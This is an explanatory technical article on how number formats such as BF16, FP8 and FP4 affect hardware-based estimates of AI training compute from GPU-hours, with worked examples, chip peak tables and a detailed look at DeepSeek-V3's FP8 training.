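# Precision mismatches in training compute estimates based on GPU-hours

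## How compute is estimated from GPU-hours and where the number format enters

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a binary version of scientific notation. Chip speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. Current AI chips reach hundreds of trillions of FLOP/s, or hundreds of teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s), and the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips or more for months.

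People want to know a model's total training compute because models trained with more compute tend to perform better, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Some laws also impose extra duties above a training compute threshold. Yet few developers publish the figure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and said that outsiders had generally overestimated their compute. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) and noted that large AI laboratories usually keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons.

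Outsiders estimate training compute in two ways. They either multiply how long the chips ran by how fast they ran, or count the operations that the model's design requires. The number format, which sets how many bits the chips use for each number, affects only the first method.

### Multiplying chip time by speed

Developers train most large models on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do a great many multiplications in parallel. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, and some developers publish the total on a model card, the short document that accompanies a released model. The hardware-based estimate turns that total into operations:

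Training compute = GPU-seconds × dense peak × utilisation rate

GPU-seconds are the number of GPUs multiplied by the seconds each one ran. The dense peak is the highest FLOP/s that the chip's maker states for a given number format. It excludes the doubling that Nvidia advertises for sparse matrices, in which half the entries are zero. The utilisation rate is the share of the peak that the run reached. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory, for messages from other chips, or for an earlier step to finish.

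Estimators often have little information to work with. In an example from *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI's database, OpenAI had reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of computing on a V100, an Nvidia GPU from 2017. Epoch multiplies 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, a peak of 125 TFLOP/s and a utilisation rate of 0.3 to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Both the utilisation rate and the peak are assumptions. OpenAI had not stated the number format, so Epoch used the 16-bit peak, reasoning that a major company training a model in 2020 would probably have used 16-bit arithmetic.

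Guesses at utilisation vary widely. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large distributed runs at 30–50%. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives 20–60% for language models. A later cost analysis by Epoch assumes 15–35% for pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns from a large amount of text.

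The usual measure is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and MFU compares the speed at which a run gets through them with the speed of the chip on paper:

MFU = (tokens per second per GPU × model FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP/s

The numerator of model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the achieved throughput, the FLOP/s of useful work that each GPU delivered. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later. MFU doesn't count this recomputation as useful work, even though the GPU spent time on it.

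The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a language model on Nvidia B300 chips, gives a steady-state MFU of 21% in pre-training. Measured against the stated peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, this is about 470 TFLOP/s per GPU. Slow stretches after restarts lowered the average over all executed steps to 18%. An estimate based on total GPU-hours should use the 18% figure, or a lower one if the total includes hours when the cluster was idle.

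### Counting the operations

The analytic count needs no information about chips at all:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts to improve its predictions. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP used per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which determines how to change the parameters, calculates how the error depends on each layer's weights and on its inputs. The second result is needed to continue the calculation in the previous layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so together they add 4 FLOP.

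For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. This is one of eight worked examples in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models.

The formula counts only "active" parameters because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks (the experts), and the parameters in the others require no computation for that token. The formula also leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. That part grows with the length of the text, but omitting it usually makes little difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues compare the simple formula's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

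Differences in how operations are counted can cause an error of the same size, regardless of number format. Chips perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction, which some authors and some measuring software count as one operation. Chipmakers count it as two in their peak figures, as does Epoch AI, and the 6 in the formula is based on the same convention. A figure in "multiply-adds" therefore needs doubling before comparison with a hardware-based estimate.

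Epoch AI prefers to count operations when the data allow either method, because a hardware-based estimate typically relies on an assumed utilisation rate. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method for regulators, because GPU logs are simple to work with, cover any training technique, and reveal less about a model's design. These positions are compatible, since a regulator can ask the developer for the measured utilisation, while an outsider generally has to guess it. Outsiders still use GPU-hours when a developer has not disclosed the parameter count or the number of tokens.

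Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the two methods agreed to within a factor of two, even with some guessed inputs. That agreement gives some support to the methods, but mistaking an H100's 8-bit peak for its 16-bit peak also causes a factor-of-two error. A mistake over the format can therefore go unnoticed because it is no larger than the ordinary disagreement between the methods.

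### What a number format is

A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits, and fraction bits. The exponent bits set the scale as a power of two, much as scientific notation uses a power of ten, and the fraction bits hold the digits. More exponent bits give a wider range of values, and more fraction bits give finer steps between them.

| Format | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Distinct values from 1 up to, but not including, 2 | Largest value |
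|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 128 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 448 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 57,344 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

BF16 keeps the 8 exponent bits of FP32, the older 32-bit standard, but drops most of the fraction ("mantissa") bits. It covers nearly the same range in much coarser steps, which suits neural networks. FP8 has two layouts, named for their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. FP4 is so coarse that, apart from the sign, it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

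8-bit and 4-bit formats can represent so few values that training in them works only with scale factors. The program stores a scale factor beside each block of numbers, and the true value is the stored number times the factor. DeepL, a translation company that trains its own models in FP8, writes the product of two such numbers as (A_fp8 × A_scale) × (B_fp8 × B_scale), with 32-bit scales.

Developers take this trouble for speed. Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, and GPUs have dedicated circuits for it, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. To multiply two fractions, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other. A BF16 fraction has 8 bits, counting the leading 1 that the format doesn't store, so multiplying two of them takes 8 × 8 = 64 one-bit products. FP8 in the E4M3 layout takes 16, and FP4 takes 4. Smaller multipliers use less silicon and power,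 so designers can fit more of them on a chip. The wiring between memory and the matrix circuits also moves a fixed number of bits per clock tick, so it delivers twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones in the same time.

Chipmakers usually offer about a twofold gain in speed from BF16 to FP8. This is less than the fourfold gain that the multiplier circuits alone might suggest, most likely because data delivery only doubles and the circuits that add up the products stay wide. Erben and colleagues give the rule of thumb that halving the width typically doubles the operations per second. Nvidia's H100 has an advertised FP8 speed of about 2,000 TFLOP/s, according to Colfax Research, a group that writes technical guides to GPU programming. The BF16 figure is about half that.

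### Why the count stays put and the peak moves

Passing one token through a layer with a 4,096 by 16,384 weight matrix takes 67 million multiplications and about as many additions, or 134 million FLOP. In FP8, the chip does the same 67 million multiplications with narrower numbers and finishes sooner. The scale factors add little work compared with the matrix multiplication. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens doesn't depend on the width of the numbers, so switching from BF16 to FP8 or FP4 changes the training time but not the FLOP count.

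Epoch AI considers the possibility that operations are more valuable in some number formats than in others, but applies no multiplier for it. The European Commission likewise tells providers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". One could argue for giving a 4-bit multiplication less weight than a 16-bit one because it is less precise. In some support of equal counting, Erben and colleagues note that, for the same number of FLOP, a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16. That comparison does not cover formats below 16 bits, so it does not settle how much a model learns from an FP4 operation. Anyone who wants to weight operations by format can do so after the count and disclose the weighting.

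The rule breaks down at extremely low precision. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, a design with one-bit weights that replaces multiplications with additions, and suggest that the 6 in the formula might fall to about 0.16 for such models. They divide 6 by a ratio of energy use (7.66 picojoules to 0.20), so the result reflects energy more than the number of operations. Removing every multiplication and keeping every addition would at most halve the operation count. This exception does not apply to BF16, FP8 and FP4, because the chip still multiplies in those formats.

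The number format enters the hardware-based estimate through the peak throughput. It can also enter through the utilisation rate, because MFU is a fraction of peak throughput and authors use different peaks. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses the peak for the precision of the run. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the computer systems that train and run language models, always uses the BF16 peak. An MFU of 40% for an FP8 run can therefore mean two quite different speeds, depending on the definition.

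Suppose that 1,000 H100s train a model for 30 days and that each achieves about 400 TFLOP/s. The cluster runs for 1,000 × 30 × 86,400 = 2.59 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds, so the training compute is 2.59 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This calculation doesn't use the GPU's peak throughput or the number format, because the achieved throughput is already known.

Estimators usually don't know the throughput each GPU achieved during training, so they calculate it by multiplying the GPU's peak throughput by a utilisation rate. The peak depends on the number format. The H100's dense peak is about 989 TFLOP/s in BF16 and about 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP8.

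| Peak (TFLOP/s) | Utilisation rate | Implied throughput per GPU (TFLOP/s) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 989 (BF16) | 40% | 396 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,979 (FP8) | 20% | 396 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,979 (FP8) | 40% | 792 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 989 (BF16) | 20% | 198 | 0.5 × 10²⁴ |

The first two rows correctly describe the same run in two ways. The third row has a precision mismatch because the estimator uses the FP8 peak for an FP8 run but keeps a 40% utilization based on experience with BF16, which doubles the total. The fourth row has the opposite mistake, which halves the total. The third row's figure would be correct for an FP8 run that reached 40% of the FP8 peak, but whole training runs rarely speed up by as much as the peak increases, so an estimator needs evidence before assuming that utilization.

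If the developer has disclosed the model's size, the analytic count can reveal the error. For a model with 20 billion active parameters, 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to roughly 8.6 trillion training tokens and 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to about 17 trillion. If the developer also reported training on 9 trillion tokens, that would rule out the larger estimate.

The European Commission's guidance leaves room for the same mistake because it defines the peak in its hardware formula as the GPU's theoretical performance without specifying a number format. In its example, a language model takes 370,000 GPU-hours to train on H100s. The Commission uses the 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s and 50% utilisation to estimate 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A provider who used the FP8 peak from the datasheet and kept the 50% utilisation would report 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same GPU-hours. Erben and colleagues specify that the peak should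 be the one for the format used in training.

An estimator should therefore first identify the number format used for the matrix multiplications, since those account for almost all the work. The format determines which dense peak to look up for the chip. The estimator should then choose a utilisation rate, which has to be a fraction of that same peak; a rate measured against a different peak needs converting. If the developer has published enough detail for an analytic count, the estimator can compare the result with it. The reported estimate should include the format, peak and utilisation rate used, so that a reader with better information can redo the calculation.

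## Identifying the number format and the peak that goes with it

Chipmakers publish a peak for each number format, but many developers don't disclose which format they trained in. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) covers 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025. Epoch searched the models' technical reports and code but could identify the training format of only 272, about a third. The rest include many recent high-profile models, because their developers have published few details of the training.

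### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence is a passage on numerical precision in the training section of a technical report, because the people who ran the training wrote it about that run. Most runs use several formats, though, and the right peak is the one for the format used in the matrix multiplications. Reflection AI, for example, used BF16 for most of the weights and intermediate values of its Beam model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, but used FP32 for a master copy of every parameter, the optimiser's records and the small router that picks the experts for each token. The right peak for Beam is the BF16 one. For an H100, Nvidia lists a dense BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s and an ordinary FP32 peak of 67 TFLOP/s, so an estimator who saw "FP32" in a report like this and used the FP32 peak would get an estimate about fifteen times too low.

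The next sources to check are training code and configuration files. Epoch AI searched for strings such as `dtype`, `fp16`, `mixed_precision` and `torch.amp` and examined the text around each one. A configuration file can be more exact than prose, but developers keep editing a repository after the model is released, and its settings may belong to later fine-tuning. Epoch AI therefore trusts the report when it conflicts with the code, but acknowledges that some details appear only in the code. A 16-bit setting doesn't rule out FP8. In Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training software, developers switch on FP8 as an extra option alongside BF16, so an estimator has to check for both.

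Model cards are weaker evidence of the training format than reports are. They are written mainly for people who want to run the model, so a line such as "tensor type: BF16" usually describes the downloadable file rather than the training run. A card that states a format next to the GPU-hours is about as strong evidence as a report.

If none of these documents names a format, the chip still limits the options. The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, has no circuits for multiplying FP8 numbers, so its datasheet has no FP8 row. A program on an A100 can store values in FP8 to save memory, but it has to convert them to a wider format before multiplying, so the BF16 peak of 312 TFLOP/s still applies. The datasheet's INT8 row, which lists 624 trillion operations per second for 8-bit integers, is irrelevant to an FP8 estimate. Nvidia added FP8 circuits in the H100 and FP4 circuits in the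 next generation, Blackwell (the B200 and B300).

A chip's support for a format doesn't prove that a developer used it. For example, Reflection AI trained Beam in BF16 on Blackwell chips, which also support FP8 and FP4.

The developer's identity and the date of the run are the weakest evidence of the number format. Epoch's accuracy check supports this ranking. Its software, which used the language model GPT-4.1 to interpret the extracts, got 8 of 194 hand-labelled cases wrong, mostly where it had to infer the format from clues such as the chips available at the time or a software library's defaults.

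### Released weights and separate training phases

The format of a model's published weights is poor evidence of its training format, because converting weights after training takes little compute. Reflection AI offers Beam in BF16 (934 GiB), FP8 (469 GiB) and NVFP4 (about 274 GiB), Nvidia's version of FP4 with a scale factor for every 16 values. It made both smaller versions from the BF16 weights without further training. The FP8 conversion only scales and rounds the numbers. Preparing the NVFP4 version took about six hours on eight B300s, or roughly 48 GPU-hours, while pre-training took about 3.2 million GPU-hours (6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days). The dense FP4 peak of these chips is six times the BF16 peak, so an estimator who inferred the training format from the NVFP4 files could overestimate Beam's training compute sixfold.

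In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. It trained the model on H100s, which have no FP4 circuits, so the FP4 peak can't apply to that training run. The released files don't show whether the matrix multiplications were in BF16 or FP8. Sometimes the released format and the main training format are the same, as with DeepSeek-V3, which used FP8 for both.

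One label may also not cover all of training. After pre-training, developers usually train a model on longer texts and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. Reflection AI's software has separate precision settings for each kind of workload. For Beam, the company kept the output layer in BF16 during pre-training and switched it to FP32 for reinforcement learning, which reduced mismatches between the copy of the model being trained and the copies generating attempts.

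GPU-hours from reinforcement learning can also mix number formats, because generating attempts needs only forward passes and developers can run it in a different format from training. During Beam's main campaign, between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs were generating attempts for every GPU that was training. The campaign occupied about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, or roughly 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice the pre-training total. If Reflection AI had published only a grand total of GPU-hours, the pre-training format would have applied to less than a third of them. An estimator should split the hours by phase where possible, separate training from generation, and add up the compute estimates for each part.

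### How quickly new formats spread

When a developer hasn't disclosed the number format, other developers' practice gives some indication of it. Epoch AI found that FP16 and BF16 each gained some early users in their first two years, reached half of models by about the third year and became the default within five. In May 2025 it projected that FP8 could be standard by around 2028 if it followed the same path, with 4-bit training perhaps later. That path would put FP8 at roughly half of new models in 2026 or 2027.

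The curve is based on models whose format is known, and these may not be typical. Epoch also observed that the first runs to use a new format tend to be large, often around or above the 90th percentile of compute for their year. FP8 may therefore be more common among the largest models than it is on average.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) describes a shift between 2019 and 2025 from 32-bit to 16-bit training, and only a partial shift to 8-bit. Individual developers' choices varied in 2025 and 2026. DeepL trains its own models in FP8, but Reflection AI still chose BF16 for Beam, which it released in November 2026.

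Evidence on FP4 comes mostly from small experiments. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on up to 160 billion tokens. A full run took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP by Hu's count of operations per token. Beam's pre-training took about 360 times as much, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. All ten of Hu's FP4 recipes finished with a training loss (a measure of prediction error) 0.9% to 6.5% higher than BF16's, although one did slightly better than BF16 on separate test text. There are also larger FP4 runs. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it was training the two larger models of its Nemotron 3 family in NVFP4.

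For an undisclosed 2026 run on H100s, an estimator should consider both BF16 and FP8. On Blackwell chips, FP4 is also possible, but the estimator should not make it the main assumption without positive evidence.

Epoch AI's older guide to estimating training compute shows how quickly such defaults go out of date. It recommended assuming FP32 for models from before 2019 and whenever the format was in doubt. For large models from companies, it recommended assuming the fastest format, which at the time was FP16 or BF16, because companies had the engineers and the financial incentive to use it. For academic work, it suggested looking up the software's default format. Most of the PhD students Epoch had asked made no active effort to optimise their runs.

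The rule for companies worked while the fastest suitable format was 16-bit. Applying it to Beam would mean choosing FP4, which would produce the same sixfold error as the released files. The guide's caution about Tensor Cores is also outdated. Epoch doubted that most models would suit them, because they often need matrix dimensions that are multiples of 8, and suggested using the ordinary FP16 peak or a lower utilisation rate. Developers of large models now design for the hardware. For example, Reflection AI chose the size of Beam's attention heads partly because more of the available GPU software supported it.

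Uncertainty about whether Tensor Cores were used still matters for older and smaller models. MedBERT, a model for medical data, took one week to train on a single V100. Its developers reported neither the number format nor whether they used the Tensor Cores, and Epoch AI judged that these two unknowns could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. With the Tensor Core peak of 125 TFLOP/s and 30% utilisation, a week comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a quarter of that is 5.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch doesn't break the factor down, but the V100 does ordinary FP16 arithmetic at about a quarter of its Tensor Core speed, which would account for it. In FP32 without Tensor Cores, the peak is about an eighth of 125 TFLOP/s, although a run would probably achieve higher utilisation at such a low peak.

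### Dense peaks by chip and format

Once the format is known, the estimator can look up the peak in the table, which gives dense peaks per chip in TFLOP/s. The last two columns show the peak ratio, the dense peak in the lower-precision format divided by the dense peak in BF16.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | FP8 ÷ BF16 | FP4 ÷ BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | none | none | – | – |
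| Nvidia H100 and H800 (SXM) | 989 | 1,979 | none | 2 | – |
| Nvidia B200, eight-GPU board | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 2 | 4 |
| Nvidia B200, GB200 rack | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 4 |
| Nvidia B300, eight-GPU board | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 2 | 6 |
| Nvidia B300, GB300 rack | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 2 | 6 |
| Nvidia Rubin (preliminary) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Google TPU7x (Ironwood) | 2,307 | 4,614 | none | 2 | – |
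| Amazon Trainium3 | about 670 | about 2,520 | about 2,520 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export rules, with slower links between chips but the same matrix speed. Servers for large-scale training normally use the SXM module. The H100 also comes as a PCIe card with a lower power limit and a dense BF16 peak of only about 756 TFLOP/s. If a developer doesn't name the version, Epoch AI recommends assuming the faster SXM version for a model trained on a server cluster.

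Datasheet figures often need converting before use. Nvidia's H100 page lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, but these figures assume sparse matrices. The Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page explains that the dense values are half as large. Because sparsity and the switch from BF16 to FP8 each double the peak, 1,979 is both the sparse BF16 peak and the dense FP8 peak. An estimator who copies it from the BF16 row therefore makes the same twofold error as one who mistakes BF16 training for FP8.

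Halving the sparse peak doesn't give the dense peak for FP4 on the B300. Nvidia lists 144 petaFLOP/s (144,000 TFLOP/s) with sparsity for an eight-GPU board of either B200s or B300s, but the dense figure is 72 petaFLOP/s for the B200 board and 108 for the B300 board. Dividing 108 by eight gives the 13,500 TFLOP/s per GPU in the table, while halving the sparse figure would give only 9,000.

The B300 is also the first Nvidia chip on which FP4 is more than four times as fast as BF16. Nvidia raised the dense FP4 speed by half compared with the B200 and left BF16 and FP8 unchanged, so the ratio rose from 4 to 6. The gap is wider on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. For a data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, Nvidia gives totals of 160 exaFLOP/s (millions of TFLOP/s) in BF16, 700 in FP8 and 1,400 for FP4 training, or 4,000, 17,500 and 35,000 TFLOP/s per chip. Nvidia also lists a higher FP4 figure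 for inference (running a finished model), but it assumes sparsity and is therefore unsuitable for training estimates.

Amazon's Trainium3 departs from the usual pattern in another way. It is nearly four times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, but no faster in FP4 than in FP8. An estimator who started from the BF16 peak and doubled it for each halving of the width would underestimate the FP8 peak by almost a factor of two, but would get the FP4 peak about right because the two errors roughly cancel.

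The larger the ratio between two formats' peaks, the larger the error from assuming the wrong format. If 1,000 Rubin GPUs train a model for 30 days at an assumed 40% utilisation, the estimate is 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the BF16 peak, 1.8 × 10²⁵ with the FP8 peak and 3.6 × 10²⁵ with the FP4 peak. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The BF16 estimate is below that threshold, and the other two are above it.

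Using an integer peak in place of a floating-point one can cause even larger errors on the newest chips. An A100 does INT8 arithmetic at twice its BF16 speed, so the INT8 row looks like a plausible substitute for a missing FP8 row. Nvidia has since cut back the INT8 circuits, and Rubin's INT8 peak is 250 trillion operations per second, one-seventieth of its FP8 peak.

### Where published peaks disagree

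Published peaks differ even when the chip and format are known. Hu derives the dense BF16 peak of a Blackwell GPU from Nvidia's specification of 360 PFLOP/s with sparsity for a GB200 rack of 72 GPUs. Dividing by 72 gives 5,000 TFLOP/s per GPU, and halving that for dense matrices gives 2,500 TFLOP/s. Reflection AI uses 2,250 TFLOP/s for Beam.

Most of this disagreement comes from product versions. Nvidia sells Blackwell GPUs both on eight-GPU boards and in racks, and the rack versions have a peak about 11% higher. Reflection AI trained Beam in GB300 racks but calculated its utilisation from the peak of the B300 "Max-Q", a name Nvidia uses for power-saving versions. An estimator who multiplied Beam's reported utilisation by 2,500 TFLOP/s instead would overstate the speed of the run by about 11%.

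Press tables can cause larger errors. When Nvidia announced the B300, it gave the FP4 speed but left the speeds of other formats unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* estimated 7.5 PFLOP/s for dense FP8, assuming that FP8 had improved as much as FP4, and marked the number with a question mark. The actual figure for the B300 on Nvidia's eight-GPU board was 4.5 PFLOP/s, so a compute estimate based on the guess would be two-thirds too high.

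A later table, in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, lists a dense BF16 peak of 2.25 PFLOP/s for the B200 but a sparse one of 5 PFLOP/s for the B300. A reader comparing the columns would conclude that BF16 speed more than doubled between the two chips, when it hardly changed. In the B300 column, the FP4 figure of 15 PFLOP/s is dense, so dividing it by the sparse BF16 figure gives a peak ratio of 3 instead of 6. Computing the ratio is a quick check, because a ratio that differs from the one in the maker's specifications suggests that one row is dense and the other sparse.

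A forum estimate of DeepSeek-V3's training compute used 1,400 TFLOP/s as the H800's FP8 peak, 29% below the 1,979 in the table. The lower number is close to the PCIe card's dense FP8 peak of about 1,513, but it would also be a reasonable guess at the chip's sustained speed. If it was such a guess, multiplying it by an ordinary utilisation rate counts some of the losses twice.

### Advertised and attainable speed

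No chip sustains its advertised peak for long, even when it only multiplies large matrices. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) measured how close chips come. They multiplied square BF16 matrices with sides from 1,024 to 65,536 on one A100 and on one of the two processors in an AMD MI250X GPU, and recorded the highest sustained speed. For the H100 in Nvidia's GH200 module, they took a figure from Nvidia's benchmark guide.

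| Chip | Advertised dense BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | Best sustained speed (TFLOP/s) | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 280 | 90% |
| H100 (GH200) | 989 | 813 | 82% |
| Half of an MI250X | 191.5 | 125 | 65% |

These figures put a practical ceiling on utilisation. A whole training run also loses time to memory and communication, so its utilisation should be well below the share in the last column. If an estimate implies that H100s ran at 90% of their BF16 peak, at least one input is wrong, and one likely explanation is that the run used FP8.

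Actual speed also depends heavily on software. Singh and colleagues found that one matrix multiplication in a 320-billion-parameter model reached only 6% of the MI250X's peak, while others reached 55%. The cause was the order in which the program stored one of the matrices. Changing the layout made that operation nearly eight times as fast and cut the total computation time of each training step from 30.1 to 13.2 seconds. Two runs on the same chip in the same format can therefore have very different utilisation rates, which can't be predicted from the datasheet.

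The advertised dense peak is a better convention than the sustained speed, although the sustained speed is more realistic. Anyone can look up the advertised peak, and it doesn't depend on a particular benchmark. Most published utilisation rates are also fractions of the advertised peak, as are the typical ranges that estimators borrow. One of Singh and colleagues' runs, on 512 MI250X halves, reached 41% of the advertised peak, or 63% of the measured one. Multiplying the measured peak by 41% would underestimate the compute by about a third.

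The measurements cover only BF16, and a chip may fall further short of its peak in FP8 or FP4. The peak ratios in the table compare advertised speeds, so they don't show how much faster even a pure matrix multiplication would run.

### Fleets with more than one kind of chip

Some developers train on several kinds of chip and publish only the total GPU-hours. Pilz and colleagues calculate a system's capacity by adding up the advertised dense peaks of all its chips in one format. For example, xAI's Colossus supercomputer probably had about 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s in March 2025. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same matrix speed, so 200,000 × 989 TFLOP/s gives the 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s that Pilz and colleagues report for 16-bit arithmetic.

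For a training run, the weights should be the GPU-hours of each chip, since some chips may have joined late or worked only on part of the run:

Average peak = sum of (GPU-hours × dense peak) ÷ total GPU-hours

A run with 600,000 GPU-hours on H100s and 400,000 on A100s, all in BF16, has a weighted average peak of 0.6 × 989 + 0.4 × 312 ≈ 718 TFLOP/s. At 35% utilisation, the million GPU-hours come to 9.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Using a simple mean of the two peaks, 650 TFLOP/s, would make the estimate about 9% too low.

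The format has to be one that each chip supports. If the developer used FP8 wherever the hardware allowed it, the H100 peak rises to 1,979 TFLOP/s, but the A100 peak stays at 312 because the A100 can't multiply in FP8. The average is then about 1,312 TFLOP/s, which is 1.8 times the BF16 average instead of twice.

A single average also assumes the same utilisation on every chip, which is doubtful when fast and slow chips work on one job. All chips must normally finish one training step before the next begins, so the faster chips spend part of each step waiting unless the developer gives them more of the work. It is safer to make a separate hardware-based estimate for each kind of chip and add the results. If the H100s in the BF16 example reached 25% utilisation and the A100s 40%, the total would be 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth less than the estimate with a uniform 35%.

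## Runs that mix number formats

A run on one kind of chip can still involve several peaks, because developers use narrow formats only for operations that tolerate them. The estimator then needs to know what share of the operations ran in each format and combine the peaks correctly.

DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient case because its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, has described its number formats in unusual detail. DeepSeek pre-trained the mixture-of-experts model, which has 671 billion parameters with 37 billion active for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's engineers on how the hardware shaped the model, reports that no large open model had been trained in FP8 before it.

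### What DeepSeek ran in FP8

Most of the arithmetic in a language model happens in linear layers, which multiply a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. Training needs three matrix multiplications for each linear layer. Two of them involve gradients, numbers that measure how the prediction error responds to small changes.

| Multiplication | What the chip multiplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
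| Forward | the layer's inputs and its weights | the layer's outputs |
| Input gradient | the gradient at the outputs and the weights | the gradient at the inputs, which the previous layer needs |
| Weight gradient | the layer's inputs and the gradient at the outputs | the direction in which to change the weights |

Training a linear layer takes three matrix multiplications, one for the forward pass, one for the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs, and one for the gradient with respect to its weights. Each takes 2 FLOP per weight per token, and together they add up to the factor of 6 in the analytic compute count. DeepSeek ran all three in FP8.

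Before each multiplication, the program converts the inputs to FP8. For each small group of numbers, it finds the largest absolute value, chooses a scale factor that maps this value to the top of the FP8 range, and rounds the scaled numbers. For activations (the values that pass between layers), a group is 128 neighbouring values of one token. For weights, it is a 128-by-128 block. Small groups limit the effect of outliers, because a single scale factor for a whole matrix would let one outlier push most of the other values towards zero. The multiplication produces results in BF16 or FP32.

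DeepSeek used the E4M3 layout throughout, whereas earlier FP8 schemes used E5M2 for gradients. Both layouts have the same peak throughput on Nvidia's chips, so an estimator doesn't need to know which one a developer chose.

Several operations stayed in BF16 or FP32: the embedding, which looks up a vector for each token; the output head, which turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary; the gating that picks the experts; normalisation, which rescales activations; and the attention operators. Within an attention layer, only the step that compares each token with earlier ones and averages the results stayed in BF16 or FP32. The linear layers that prepare the inputs to that step and process its output ran in FP8.

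DeepSeek stored the master weights and accumulated gradients in FP32, the optimiser's running averages in BF16, and one set of activations in a custom 12-bit format. These storage formats affect memory use and rounding error but not the GPU's peak throughput, which depends only on the format of the numbers that enter the matrix multiplications.

DeepSeek first tested the scheme on models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and their training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from a BF16 run.

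### Adding up the products

Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products. The sum needs more digits than the inputs have, so the matrix circuits accumulate it in a wider format, though on the H800 this format is still narrower than FP32. According to Zhao and colleagues, the circuit aligns 32 products at a time by their exponents, keeps 13 fraction bits (14 bits with the leading 1) and cuts off the rest. Once a running sum reaches 4,096, the smallest step that 14 bits can represent is 0.5, so adding a product of 0.4 changes nothing. DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices, where each output was a sum of 4,096 products, and found errors of up to nearly 2%.

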